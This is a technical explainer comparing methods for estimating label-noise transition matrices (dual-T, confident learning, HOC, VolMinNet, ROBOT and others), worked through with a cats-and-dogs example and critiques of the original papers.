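The dual-T estimate of the noise rate is therefore 21.8%, and the true rate is 20%. The T-estimator uses 0.97 directly and gives 3%. The average total variation (half the summed absolute error of a row, averaged over the rows) is 0.17 for the T-estimator and 0.018 for dual-T.

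The improvement comes from the counted table, which is the same whether the network outputs 0.97, 0.8 or 0.6 for the cats. In all three cases the predicted class is "cat", and 4,000 of the 5,000 photographs in that group are labeled "cat". The network's overconfidence affects the estimate only through the clean-to-intermediate table, which sets the weights for mixing the two rows of counts. The remaining error of 0.018 arises because the formula drops the clean class and so applies the row of counts for predicted dogs to 3% of the cats. As a result, the dual-T estimate shows slightly too much noise, whereas the T-estimator shows too little.

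### Probabilities in one table, predicted classes in the other

The clean-to-intermediate table uses the network's probabilities, so 3% of cats have the intermediate class "dog", while the counted table uses the predicted class, so no cat does. *Dual T* gives the predicted class as one example of how to generate intermediate labels, but the predicted class is not a draw from the distribution that defines Y′.

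The method of assigning intermediate classes affects the estimate. Under the definition, an analyst would draw each photograph's intermediate class at random, using the network's fitted probabilities. The group "cat" would then contain 4,850 cats and 150 dogs, of which 3,880 + 30 = 3,910 would carry the label "cat". The diagonal of the counted table would fall to 0.782, and that of the final estimate to 0.97 × 0.782 + 0.03 × 0.218 = 0.765. If the analyst instead used predicted classes in both tables, the clean-to-intermediate table would be the identity matrix, because both anchor points have the correct predicted class, and the final estimate would equal the counted table.

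| Clean-to-intermediate table | Counted table | Estimate of T₁₁ (truth 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Predicted classes (the dual-T estimator) | 0.782 |
| Probabilities | Classes drawn at the network's odds | 0.765 |
| Predicted classes | Predicted classes | 0.800 |

The last row is exact only because the network classifies every animal correctly. If it mistook some dogs for cats, the group of predicted cats would contain photographs from both classes, and the label frequencies in that group would mix both rows of T.

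### The order of the product

With clean classes as rows, the clean-to-intermediate table comes first in the product, because T_ij is row i of that table times column j of the counted table. The algorithm listing in *Dual T* reverses the factors, which would be correct only if both tables were transposed so that their columns summed to one.

In the cats and dogs example the order makes no difference, because both tables have the same symmetric form. It does matter for a clean-to-intermediate table of [[0.97, 0.03], [0.10, 0.90]] and a counted table of [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]]:

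| Order | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-to-intermediate table first (correct) | (0.785, 0.215) | (0.350, 0.650) |
| Counted table first | (0.796, 0.204) | (0.361, 0.639) |

The rows sum to one in either order, so checking the sums does not reveal the mistake. Tests on artificial noise may also miss it. Zhang and colleagues note that two pair-flip matrices give the same product in either order, as do two symmetric-noise matrices. If both estimated tables are close to one of these patterns, reversing their order hardly changes the result.

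### A label is easier to fit than a probability

*Dual T* justifies the method with the intuition that a network needs to learn much less to predict the right class than to estimate the class probabilities accurately. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, while a label is one of C classes, and choosing the most probable class discards most of the information in the probabilities. The paper's theorem formalizes this by showing that the dual-T estimator has the smaller error if the error in the noisy posterior is at least as large as the combined errors from counting and from fitting the labels.

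*Dual T* illustrates the intuition by claiming that the network learns a recorded label correctly as long as the fitted probability of that label is above 1/C, even though the error in the probability itself can be as large as 1 − 1/C. This threshold is correct for two classes, where it equals one half, but too low for three or more. For example, a network that outputs (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) gives label 1 a probability above one third but still predicts class 2. A probability above one half is always enough, so the intuition still holds with that stricter threshold.

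The recorded label is a random draw from the noisy posterior, so even a perfect network would match it for only 80% of the cats. The most probable label is easier to learn, and it is all that the counted table in the example needs from the network.

Later work supports the distinction between predicting classes and estimating probabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that overconfidence does no harm if only accuracy matters, and that many training losses guarantee the best possible accuracy in the limit of unlimited data without recovering the probabilities. de Juan and colleagues prove error bounds for their own counting estimator, which selects a group of examples for each class and counts the labels in it. One version requires only an accurate classifier, which they call a significantly milder requirement than accurate probabilities at individual points. Another also requires the examples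 to be ranked correctly by probability, which is a stronger requirement than accuracy but a weaker one than accurate probabilities. They add that common classifiers such as boosted trees are better at ranking examples than at estimating precise probabilities.

Predicting the class is easier than estimating its probability, but less so as the noise rate rises. At 20% noise, the true probability that a cat is labeled "cat" is 0.8, so the fitted value can be too low by almost 0.3 before the predicted class changes. At 45% noise, the true probability is 0.55, and an underestimate of just over 0.05 changes the prediction to "dog".

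## Other estimators that count noisy labels

The dual-T estimator counts labels within predicted classes, but it still takes one of its two tables from fitted probabilities. Several other estimators use only counts and differ mainly in how they group the examples. Suppose someone picks a group of photographs without looking at the labels, and 90% are cats and 10% are dogs. If the noise is class-dependent, the label frequencies in the group are, apart from chance, 0.9 times the cats' row of T plus 0.1 times the dogs' row, which is (0.74, 0.26) in the cats and dogs example. A group of only cats gives (0.8, 0.2), which is the cats' row itself. A counting estimator therefore needs either a nearly pure group for each class or a way to work out each group's mix of classes.

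### Counting in a high-scoring region

De Juan and colleagues look for one small, nearly pure group per class. They adapt selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure. In their one-sided version, the classifier always predicts the same label, such as "cat", and only decides whether to accept or reject each photograph. It must accept at least a set share of all photographs, and as few as possible of the accepted ones should carry another label. The label frequencies among the accepted photographs become the cats' row of T.

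The clean labels are missing, so the method measures purity with the noisy ones. This works if each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its column, because replacing a dog with a cat then always raises the expected share of "cat" labels. The T-estimator's search relies on the same condition, and both methods fail in the same way without it. With the earlier three-class matrix for which that search fails, this method would accept examples of class 2 for label 1 and copy their row into row 1.

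De Juan and colleagues give two algorithms. The first uses a threshold on a score:

1. Split the noisy data into two parts (they use equal halves).
2. For each class j, train a binary classifier on the first half to tell examples labelled j from all others. It gives every example a score.
3. Sort the second half by score, highest first. For each number r, from a chosen minimum up to the whole half, compute the share of label j among the top r examples.
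4. Keep the r with the highest share, and copy the frequencies of all labels among those r examples into row j.

The held-out half is needed because a classifier that has memorized its training labels would accept exactly the training examples labelled j, and the share would be 100%.

In the cats and dogs example, the second half contains 2,500 cats and 2,500 dogs. Suppose the score ranks every cat above every dog. The share of "cat" labels then changes as follows.

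| Accepted photographs | Cats among them | Dogs among them | Expected share of "cat" labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.057 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.018 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| 3,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.007 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.006 |

De Juan and colleagues saw the same three phases on CIFAR-10. The share fluctuates when few images have been accepted, then settles on a plateau close to the true diagonal entry, and finally drops sharply as images of other classes enter the group. With less data, the plateau was shorter and noisier. They advise accepting as many examples as the plateau allows, because this minimizes random error without adding impurity.

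The algorithm does not apply this advice automatically. It takes the highest share wherever it occurs, which is often in a chance run of labels near the top of the list. With a minimum of 50 photographs, the highest share in the example averages about 0.84 instead of 0.80. Raising the minimum to 500 lowers it to about 0.81. An analyst can avoid most of this error by plotting the curve and reading off the plateau.

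In their experiments on MNIST and on Letter, a dataset of 20,000 examples of the 26 letters, de Juan and colleagues set the minimum group size to 1/200 of all the data, or 1% of the held-out half. With ten equally common classes, this is a tenth of each class. With 100 classes it is a whole class, so the group would have to include even the most ambiguous examples. A dataset like CIFAR-100 therefore needs a lower minimum, which makes its counts less precise.

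The second algorithm replaces the score with a loss. Accepting a photograph with label j has a loss of 0, accepting one with any other label has a loss of 1, and rejecting any photograph has a loss of c. For each c on a grid such as 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, the analyst trains a classifier on the first half to keep the total loss small. The analyst then discards classifiers that accept fewer than the minimum number of held-out examples, keeps the remaining one with the highest share of label j, and counts all labels among the examples it accepts.

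In the cats and dogs example, accepting a cat gives an average loss of 0.2 and accepting a dog gives 0.8. If c is below 0.2, the best classifier rejects everything, and if c is above 0.8, it accepts everything. If c is between 0.2 and 0.8, it accepts exactly the cats, so the plateau now covers a range of values of c.

The cost algorithm needs accurate decisions but not a correct ranking. This is a weaker requirement than the threshold algorithm's, but the cost algorithm takes more training. On Letter, a grid of 20 costs means training 520 binary classifiers instead of 26, and the measured running time was up to 43 times as long. Both algorithms work with any binary classification method, and both may do poorly on rare classes, which have few training examples.

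The height of a plateau is not necessarily the diagonal entry of T. In the cats-and-dogs example, if the noise rate were 10% and some photographs were ambiguous, the plateau would still be at 0.8, but the true entry would be 0.9. The method therefore still needs an assumption similar to the anchor-point assumption, that some region of reasonable size consists almost entirely of class j. If no such region exists, the remaining impurity causes an error that more data cannot remove. The error bound of de Juan and colleagues includes a term for this error.

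Their method is related to mixture proportion estimation, which treats the photographs labelled "cat" as a mixture of cats and mislabelled dogs and estimates the proportions. These proportions are probabilities of the clean label given the noisy one, so they differ from the entries of T. If T = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.3, 0.7]] and the classes are equally common, 90% of the examples in class 1 have label 1, but only 75% of the examples with label 1 belong to class 1. Converting between them requires the class frequencies. De Juan and colleagues describe two earlier estimators of this kind. One, which their co-author Clayton Scott published in 2015, searches exhaustively through subsets of the feature space, which is impractical. The other, by Garg and colleagues in 2021, considers only regions above a cut-off on a fixed score, much like the threshold algorithm, but handles only two classes.

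### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) designed confident learning mainly to find mislabelled examples, but it also estimates T. It uses as much of the dataset as it can, instead of a small group per class. It guesses a clean class for most examples and counts how often each guess occurs with each recorded label.

1. Obtain out-of-sample probabilities. In most of their experiments, Northcutt and colleagues divided the data into four parts, trained a network on three of them, predicted the fourth, and rotated the parts. No example's probabilities then come from a network that has seen its label.
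2. Set a threshold for each class j, equal to the average fitted probability of label j over the examples labelled j. Elkan and Noto used this average as an estimate of c, whereas here it only serves as a cut-off.
3. For each example, find the classes whose fitted probability reaches their threshold. If there is one, count the example under that class. If there are several, use the one with the highest probability. If there are none, leave the example out.
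4. Calibrate the table by scaling the counts for each noisy label so that they add up to the number of examples with that label.
5. Divide each entry by the total for its clean class to get T.

The thresholds help when a network favours one class. Suppose a network trained on the cats and dogs outputs (0.90, 0.10) for every cat and (0.55, 0.45) for every dog. The 5,000 photographs labelled "cat" are 4,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, so the threshold for "cat" is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.83. The threshold for "dog" is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.38.

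| Photograph | Probability of "cat" (threshold 0.83) | Probability of "dog" (threshold 0.38) | Predicted class | Class in confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | Cat | Dog |

Confident learning sorts all 10,000 photographs correctly, and its counts give the exact T. Counting by predicted class instead would put every photograph in one group with label frequencies (0.5, 0.5), with no row for dogs. Northcutt and colleagues use that simpler count as their baseline.

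The thresholds work here because the network's error affects them as much as it affects the individual probabilities. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the table stays correct if the network's errors only rescale and shift the probabilities of each class. The proof requires that no example reach two thresholds and that each diagonal entry of T be the largest in its column. (They write this as a condition on rows, because their matrix is the transpose of the one used here.)

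Northcutt and colleagues describe the counts as depending only on how the probabilities rank. This is nearly true, but the threshold is an average, so it also depends on the probabilities' values. Suppose that half of the 4,000 cats labelled "cat" are sharp photographs with a fitted probability of 0.75, half are blurred ones with 0.70, and the 1,000 mislabelled dogs have 0.20. The threshold is 0.62 and all the cats pass. If the probability for the sharp cats rises to 0.99, the ranking does not change, but the threshold rises to 0.716 and the blurred cats no longer pass. If the threshold were a percentile instead, the counts would depend only on the ranking. Northcutt and colleagues mention this option and leave it to future work.

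A class-specific threshold can also be a stricter test than the predicted class. With exact probabilities, the threshold for "cat" is 0.68, so a cat's fitted probability of 0.8 can fall by only 0.12 before the cat misses the threshold, but by 0.3 before its predicted class changes. A cat that misses the threshold is usually left out of the table, though. It counts as a dog only if its fitted probability of "dog" rises from 0.2 to 0.68.

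Dropping examples makes the calibration step more harmful than it looks. Suppose the fitted probabilities are exact except for 1,000 blurred cats, for which the network outputs (0.6, 0.4). The thresholds are then 0.648 for "cat" and 0.688 for "dog", so the blurred cats reach neither and are dropped.

| Noisy label | Counted as cats | Counted as dogs | Cats after calibration | Dogs after calibration |
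|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 3,200 | 1,000 | 3,810 | 1,190 |
| "Dog" | 800 | 4,000 | 833 | 4,167 |

The raw counts give the correct matrix, with diagonal entries of 0.80, since 3,200 of the 4,000 counted cats are labeled "cat" and 4,000 of the 5,000 counted dogs are labeled "dog". Calibration changes these entries to 0.82 for cats and 0.78 for dogs because it treats the missing photographs with each label as if they had the same mix of cats and dogs as the counted ones, when in fact they are all cats. Calibration is useful for estimating how many labels in the dataset are wrong. For T alone, the raw counts are better whenever the guessed classes are right, because under class-dependent noise the omitted cats have the same label frequencies as the counted ones.

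Confident learning also fails on the three-class matrix where the T-estimator's search fails, but its failure is easier to notice. With equally common classes and exact probabilities, the thresholds are about 0.43, 0.46 and 0.84. An example of class 1 has probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), which reach none of the thresholds. No example counts as class 1, so row 1 is undefined.

There is evidence on how the counts behave with real labelling errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets, mostly to their test sets. They used the table to estimate the number of wrong labels, flagged that many of the most suspicious examples, and paid five people to check each one. For two very large datasets the workers checked only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer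 than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share varied widely:

| Dataset | Examples | Errors estimated from the counts | Errors confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 |

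On CIFAR-10, the counts give an estimated label error rate of 2.75%, about five times the confirmed 0.54%. The confirmed figure is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged images, but the estimate is also inflated because the method counts an image as mislabelled when the label is correct but the network misreads it. One example is a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled as an airplane. When label errors are rare, the network's mistakes can outnumber them, making the off-diagonal entries of T too large.

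### Agreement between neighbours

Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, object that confident learning, like the T-estimator, still has to fit the noisy posterior. Their estimator, HOC ("high-order consensus"), needs a way to tell which examples are similar, but no fitted probabilities or predicted classes.

HOC mainly assumes that every example belongs to the same clean class as its two nearest neighbours, but the class itself need not be known. It treats the labels of an image and its two neighbours as three noisy labels for one image. As the first section explained, three independent noisy labels for the same image are generally enough to determine the image's transition matrix. HOC therefore also requires the three labelling errors to be independent given the clean class.

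The procedure has three steps:

1. Represent each example by the numbers that the network passes to its last layer, and find the two examples whose representations are most similar to it.
2. Count how often each label occurs, how often each pair of labels occurs on an example and its nearest neighbour, and how often each triple occurs on an example and both neighbours.
3. Search for the matrix T and the class proportions that best reproduce these frequencies.

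With two classes, the third step needs only school algebra. Let p be the share of cats, a the probability that a cat carries the label "cat", and b the probability that a dog does. In the running example, 5,000 of the 10,000 photographs carry the label "cat". For 3,400 of them the nearest neighbour carries it too, and for 2,600 both neighbours do. This gives three equations:

- p·a + (1 − p)·b = 0.50
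- p·a² + (1 − p)·b² = 0.34
- p·a³ + (1 − p)·b³ = 0.26

Let s = a + b and q = a·b. Both a and b then satisfy x² = s·x − q, so the three frequencies satisfy 0.34 = 0.50s − q and 0.26 = 0.34s − 0.50q. The solution is s = 1 and q = 0.16, so a and b are 0.8 and 0.2, and the first equation gives p = 0.5.

The triples are necessary because single labels and pairs don't determine the flip rates. If 40% of the photographs showed cats and the flip rates were 13.3% for cats and 25.5% for dogs, the frequencies of single labels and pairs would be the same as above, but about 2,710 photographs would be labeled cat all three times instead of 2,600.

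The algebra does not determine which of the two values belongs to the cats, so Zhu and colleagues assume that the correct label is the most common one for every clean class. This makes each diagonal entry of T the largest in its row. They prove that if this holds and T is invertible, exact frequencies determine T uniquely for any number of classes. The two methods above instead need each diagonal entry to be the largest in its column. HOC would recover the three-class matrix they fail on from exact frequencies, because that matrix is invertible and each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. HOC fails when most examples of a class carry the same wrong label, as under pair-flip noise above 50%, because it then assigns the rows to the wrong classes.

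For more classes, Zhu and colleagues run the third step by gradient descent, with a parametrization that keeps every row a valid probability distribution. The triples are not independent, because neighbouring examples appear in each other's triples. Using only non-overlapping triples would remove this dependence, but finding them is slow, so they draw random samples of examples and average the frequencies. Ten classes have 1,000 possible label triples, but 100 classes have a million, far more than the 50,000 images in CIFAR-100, so most of those frequencies are zero or are estimated from very few images.

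The neighbour assumption depends on the quality of the representation. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to fit nearly all their training labels, then checked how often an image and its two neighbours really belonged to the same class. For the noisy labels, the chance of an error depended on the individual image.

| Labels used for training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.99% | 99.90% |
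| 20% wrong | 89.1% | 84.3% |
| 40% wrong | 79.9% | 68.3% |

The estimated noise rate is too high when some neighbours belong to a different class from the image. Suppose each neighbour in the cats and dogs example has a 10% chance of showing the other animal, independently of the labels. Both neighbours then show the same animal as the image about 80% of the time, close to the CIFAR-10 figure for 40% noise. An image and its nearest neighbour have the same label 64.4% of the time instead of 68%, and all three labels agree 45.2% of the time instead of 52%. Fitting a single noise rate gives 23% from the pairs and 24% from the triples, although the true rate is 20%. Zhu and colleagues show that this error could be corrected if we knew how often images of each class have neighbours from another class.

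A network that has memorized its labels can also cause the opposite error, because it may place images with the same noisy label close together whatever they show. The labelling errors of neighbours are then no longer independent. If neighbours always had the same noisy label, all three frequencies in the example would be 0.5, and the solution would be a = 1 and b = 0, a matrix with no noise. HOC does not use fitted probabilities, but memorization can still affect its estimate through a representation learned from the noisy labels. A representation from a network trained on other data avoids this risk.

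HOC does not need a fitted posterior, so it can also run separately on small parts of a dataset. This partly removes the assumption that one matrix fits all examples. Zhu and colleagues estimated 300 local matrices on CIFAR-10, each from an image and its 250 nearest neighbours.

### Labels that occur together

In some datasets an example can have several labels. A photograph may be labeled both "fish" and "water", and each label has its own two-by-two matrix with the probabilities that annotators miss it or add it wrongly. Most labels are absent from most photographs, so the noisy posterior is especially hard to fit. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates the matrix for one label from how often it occurs together with another.

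Counting two noisy labels together is not enough to estimate the error rates. The four possible combinations give three free frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the two error rates for "fish", the share of photographs that really show fish, and the frequency of the label "water" with and without real fish. Li and colleagues estimate the last two from a subset of photographs whose "fish" label is probably correct. To choose this subset, they train a network briefly, before it memorizes wrong labels, and select the photographs with a small loss on "fish".

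Suppose that in this subset 90% of photographs with fish carry the label "water", and 20% of those without. The full set of 1,000 photographs has these counts:

| | Label "water" | No label "water" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "fish" | 143 | 47 | 190 |
| No label "fish" | 197 | 613 | 810 |

Of the 1,000 photographs, 340 are labelled "water". If F of the 1,000 show fish, then 0.9F + 0.2(1,000 − F) = 340, so F is 200. The same calculation for the 190 photographs labelled "fish" shows that 150 of them contain fish and 40 do not. Annotators therefore missed the fish in 50 of the 200 photographs that show them (25%) and wrongly added the label to 40 of the other 800 (5%).

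The method assumes that choosing photographs with an easy "fish" label does not change how often "water" occurs among them. This assumption fails if the easy fish are mostly underwater shots. If 98% of the selected fish photographs carried the label "water" instead of 90%, the estimated rate of missed fish would stay at 25%, but the rate of wrongly added labels would rise from 5% to 6.8%. Li and colleagues argue that the assumption roughly holds for pairs of labels that look very different. To limit the error from a bad pair, they repeat the calculation with every other label as the partner and keep the estimate closest to all the rest. Their error bound also shows that the estimate becomes imprecise for a label few photographs carry.

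## Learning the matrix and the classifier together

The T-estimator and the dual-T estimator first train a network on the noisy labels, then build the matrix, and usually train a second network with it. A third group of methods learns the classifier and the matrix in one run. These methods use loss correction with a trainable matrix T̂, so the loss compares the noisy labels only with the product of T̂'s transpose and the network's clean class posterior. After training, the network without the matrix is the classifier.

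The main argument for this design is that the matrix represents the annotators' errors, so the network doesn't have to. Every labelled example also helps determine T̂, whereas the T-estimator copies each row from a single example. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers were already adding a trainable noise layer to classifiers in 2015.

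### Choosing among equally good products

Fitting the product is not enough, because many pairs of a matrix and a clean posterior have the same product. The three explanations of the cats and dogs from the first section fit equally well, but they differ in two other ways:

| Explanation | Determinant of T | Distance between the predictions for a cat and a dog |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, photographs 80% likely to show what they seem to | 1.0 | 0.60 |
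| 10% noise, photographs 87.5% likely | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 20% noise, unmistakable photographs | 0.6 | 1.00 |

The distance is the total variation between the two probability vectors. In every row, the determinant times the distance is 0.6, which is the distance between the noisy posteriors. A method can therefore pick the third explanation by choosing either the smallest determinant or the largest distance. VolMinNet, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the first criterion, and the total variation regularization of Zhang and colleagues uses the second.

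A strong enough assumption about the classifier, such as the logistic model of Zhang, Tian and Li, makes that preference unnecessary. A one-feature logistic curve that isn't flat runs from 0 to 1, so it can't level off at 0.2 and 0.8 unless a noise matrix compresses it. A neural network can produce the compressed curve without a noise matrix.

### VolMinNet: the smallest matrix

The noisy posteriors all lie in the region whose corners are the rows of T. VolMinNet estimates T as the matrix with the smallest such region that still contains them. Because the size of the region is proportional to the determinant of the matrix, the loss adds λ times the logarithm of the determinant to the cross-entropy of the product of the estimated matrix and the classifier's output. λ is 0.0001 in all experiments.

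The code keeps the matrix valid by setting each diagonal entry to 1 and every other entry to a number between 0 and 1, then dividing each row by its total. This also makes the correct label the most common one in its row.

The method does not need anchor points if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". With three classes, every clean posterior is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The condition has two parts:

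- The region spanned by the posteriors must contain the circle inscribed in that triangle.
- No rotated copy of the triangle may also contain the region.

Suppose there are three classes and six kinds of image, one for each ordered pair of classes. Each image has probability a for the first class in its pair, 1 − a for the second and 0 for the remaining class. The condition holds whenever a is above two thirds. A dataset in which no image has a class probability above 70% can therefore be enough to determine T, although the T-estimator would fail on it.

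The condition still requires every class to have some images that certainly do not belong to it, because the circle touches each side of the triangle. With two classes, the condition is the same as having anchor points for both, so VolMinNet does not relax the anchor-point requirement in the cats and dogs example.

Li and colleagues prove that, under this condition and with an exact noisy posterior, the smallest matrix is the true one. The proof has a small gap. It assumes that T is invertible because each correct label is the most common in its row, but that property does not guarantee invertibility. The rows (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), (0.05, 0.5, 0.45) and (0.275, 0.275, 0.45) have the property, but the third is the average of the other two, so the matrix is not invertible. The theorem therefore needs invertibility as a separate assumption.

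The volume term is too weak to prevent memorization. In the cats and dogs example, moving from the identity matrix to the true one lowers it by 0.00005. A network that memorizes every label, with the identity as its matrix, lowers the cross-entropy by 0.50, about 10,000 times as much. Li and colleagues probably protect the estimate more by selecting the model on held-out noisy labels and by starting T̂ with about 0.5 on the diagonal. If the true entry is 0.8, the product of T̂ and the predicted class probabilities can't reach 0.8 at first, so training raises the diagonal and makes the predictions more certain. The first matrix that fits is then likely to be one of the noisiest candidates, which also have the smallest volume.

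### Total variation: predictions far apart

Zhang and colleagues subtract a different term from the cross-entropy, the average distance between the predicted clean posteriors of randomly paired examples. They reason that label noise cannot increase the distance between two probability vectors. For example, the vectors for a cat image and a dog image might be at distance 1 before the noise and 0.6 after it.

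Their guarantee needs anchor points as well as an invertible T. To see why, suppose a wrong pair, T′ and a clean posterior p′, also fits the noisy posterior exactly.

1. Let row i of a matrix U be p′ at the anchor point of class i. Each row of U is a valid probability vector.
2. At the anchor points, the fit requires T = U · T′.
3. Since T is invertible, so is T′, and p′ must equal the transpose of U times the true clean posterior at every example.
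4. U therefore acts like label noise applied to the true posterior, and it can't increase any distance.
5. The anchor points of two classes are at distance 1. They stay there for every pair of classes only if U merely renames the classes.

Requiring a dominant diagonal rules out the renaming. Without anchor points, step 1 fails because U need not be a matrix of probabilities, and a wrong posterior can be more spread out than the true one. Li and colleagues identify the anchor-point assumption as the main theoretical difference from VolMinNet.

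The distance term rewards confident predictions whether or not the confidence is justified. Because training balances this term against the cross-entropy, the estimated clean posteriors of ambiguous photographs can be too extreme even when the matrix is nearly right.

### Updating the matrix from running counts

Zhang and colleagues update T̂ either by gradient descent, as in VolMinNet, or by a counting method that needs no gradients for the matrix.

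It describes each row of T with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probability vectors. The parameters behave like counts of labels already seen. If the row for cats has parameters (8, 2), its mean is (0.8, 0.2), and larger parameters in the same ratio express more certainty. An analyst who then sees 80 "cat" and 20 "dog" labels on known cats applies Bayes' rule by adding these counts to the parameters, which become (88, 22).

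During training the true classes are unknown, so the method counts noisy labels against the network's own clean-label predictions. For each batch of examples, it builds the table C of these counts and updates the table of parameters A:

A ← 0.999 · A + 0.01 · C.

Dividing each row of A by its total gives the current estimate of T. The factor 0.999 gradually reduces the weight of old counts, which matters because the early predictions are poor.

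With batches of 128 photographs, half of them cats, and a network that recognizes every animal, the total of each row settles at 0.01 × 64 / 0.001 = 640. If the row for cats starts at (620.8, 19.2), the estimate starts at 620.8 / 640 = 0.97, and a typical batch lowers it by less than 0.0002. It falls to 0.86 after 1,000 batches and 0.81 after 3,000.

The resulting table resembles the counted table of the dual-T estimator, but the counting continues throughout training, while the network and the matrix are learned together. Unlike dual-T, the estimate does not need a second table of fitted probabilities.

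Learning the matrix by gradient descent is similar to counting labels. When the network's predictions are certain, the cross-entropy depends only on T̂ and on how often each noisy label occurs in each predicted class, and the T̂ that minimizes it contains exactly those frequencies. The volume and distance terms both make predictions more certain, so VolMinNet and the gradient version also learn a matrix close to the counted one.

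Counting inside the training loop has a risk that counting afterwards does not, because the counts affect the network that produces the next counts. Two cases show the effect:

- **Memorization.** Suppose the network has memorized half of the wrong labels. The 5,000 predicted cats are then 4,500 cats and 500 dogs labelled "cat", and 4,500 of the 5,000 carry the label "cat". The estimated noise rate falls to 10%, and a cleaner matrix makes further memorization easier.
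- **Ambiguity.** Suppose each photograph is only 90% likely to show the animal it seems to show. The counts then give 0.74, the same value as the T-estimator without anchor points. With 0.74 in the matrix, the network fits the labels best by outputting (1, 0), and the next counts give 0.74 again, so further training does not correct the error.

### When the posterior is wrong

Lin, Pi and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* that methods with and without anchor points all look for the smallest matrix, by some measure, whose rows enclose the noisy posteriors of the training data. If those posteriors are inaccurate, these methods fail to converge to the true matrix even with unlimited data. An overconfident network therefore makes them underestimate the noise, as it does with the T-estimator.

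Defenders of the joint methods point out that these methods do not fit a posterior and then enclose it. A single extreme output for one cat would have to be justified by a lower cross-entropy, so it does not fix a row as it does in the T-estimator. However, the product of the matrix and the classifier's output is still a fitted noisy posterior, and making the matrix trainable does not stop the network from memorizing. de Juan and colleagues agree with the critics that the methods still depend on accurate posteriors at individual points, even without the anchor-point search. Li and colleagues call the noisy posterior the bottleneck of VolMinNet.

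Lin and colleagues propose ROBOT, in which an inner step trains the network with the current T̂ and an outer step changes T̂ so that the resulting network does better on a noise-robust loss. In the GitHub repository pipilurj/ROBOT, the inner loss is the forward-corrected loss of Patrini and colleagues, and the outer loss is either the mean absolute error or reverse cross-entropy. Both outer losses are proportional to one minus the probability the network gives to the recorded label.

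Such a loss can be used to evaluate a matrix without knowing the noise rate. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the network gives every photograph of a cat a probability q of showing a cat, the average loss on those photographs is 0.8 · (1 − q) + 0.2 · q = 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1. Cross-entropy on the same labels is lowest at q = 0.8. The table shows the outer loss for several assumed noise rates when the true rate is 20% and the inner step fits as well as possible. The last column is for photographs that are only 70% likely to show a cat.

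| Assumed noise rate | Output for a certain cat | Loss, certain cat | Output for an ambiguous photograph | Loss, ambiguous photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.62 | 0.471 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.275 | 0.65 | 0.464 |
| 20% (true) | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.452 |
| 30% | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.428 |

For photographs that clearly show cats, the loss falls until the assumed noise rate reaches the true rate of 20% and then stays level, so an optimizer that starts from a matrix with less noise would stop at the true rate. For ambiguous photographs, the loss keeps falling beyond 20%, so including them in the dataset pushes the estimate above the true rate.

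ROBOT's theory justifies this step by assuming that a minimizer of the cross-entropy is also the only minimizer of the robust loss. De Juan and colleagues say this assumption often fails. It fails for the ambiguous photographs, because cross-entropy on clean labels is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.7 and the robust loss is lowest at 1. Lin and colleagues can claim that ROBOT needs neither a perfect posterior nor anchor points, but with these robust losses it does need classes that hardly overlap, which is a reasonable assumption for CIFAR-10 but not for many medical images.

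### Cycle-consistency regularization

Cheng, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Cycle-Consistency Regularization*, make a similar complaint about VolMinNet. When noisy examples are few, the fitted posterior is poor, and minimizing the volume around it gives a poor matrix. They use the relation in the table of three explanations, generalized to any number of classes: if the noisy posterior is fixed, the smallest matrix goes with the most spread-out clean posteriors. Instead of shrinking T̂, they try to spread the predictions, using three losses:

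1. The usual cross-entropy between the product and the noisy labels.
2. A loss that matches the network's output to the noisy label after a second trainable matrix, T′, has mapped the label back towards the clean classes.
3. A cycle loss, which sends the output through T̂ and then T′ and compares the result with the output itself. It trains only the network.

Cheng and colleagues describe T′ as an approximate inverse of the transition matrix, but they also require it to contain only probabilities. These requirements conflict. For example, the inverse of the matrix for the cats and dogs has 1.33 on the diagonal and −0.33 elsewhere, which are not probabilities. No matrix of probabilities can undo real label noise, so the cycle cannot return a fully certain prediction unchanged.

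The cycle loss probably helps for a different reason, by favoring confident predictions. If T̂ is the true matrix and T′ is the identity, the cycle loss is 0.22 for the output (1, 0), 0.41 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.69 for an even split. Like the total variation term, this preference suits images that clearly belong to one class.

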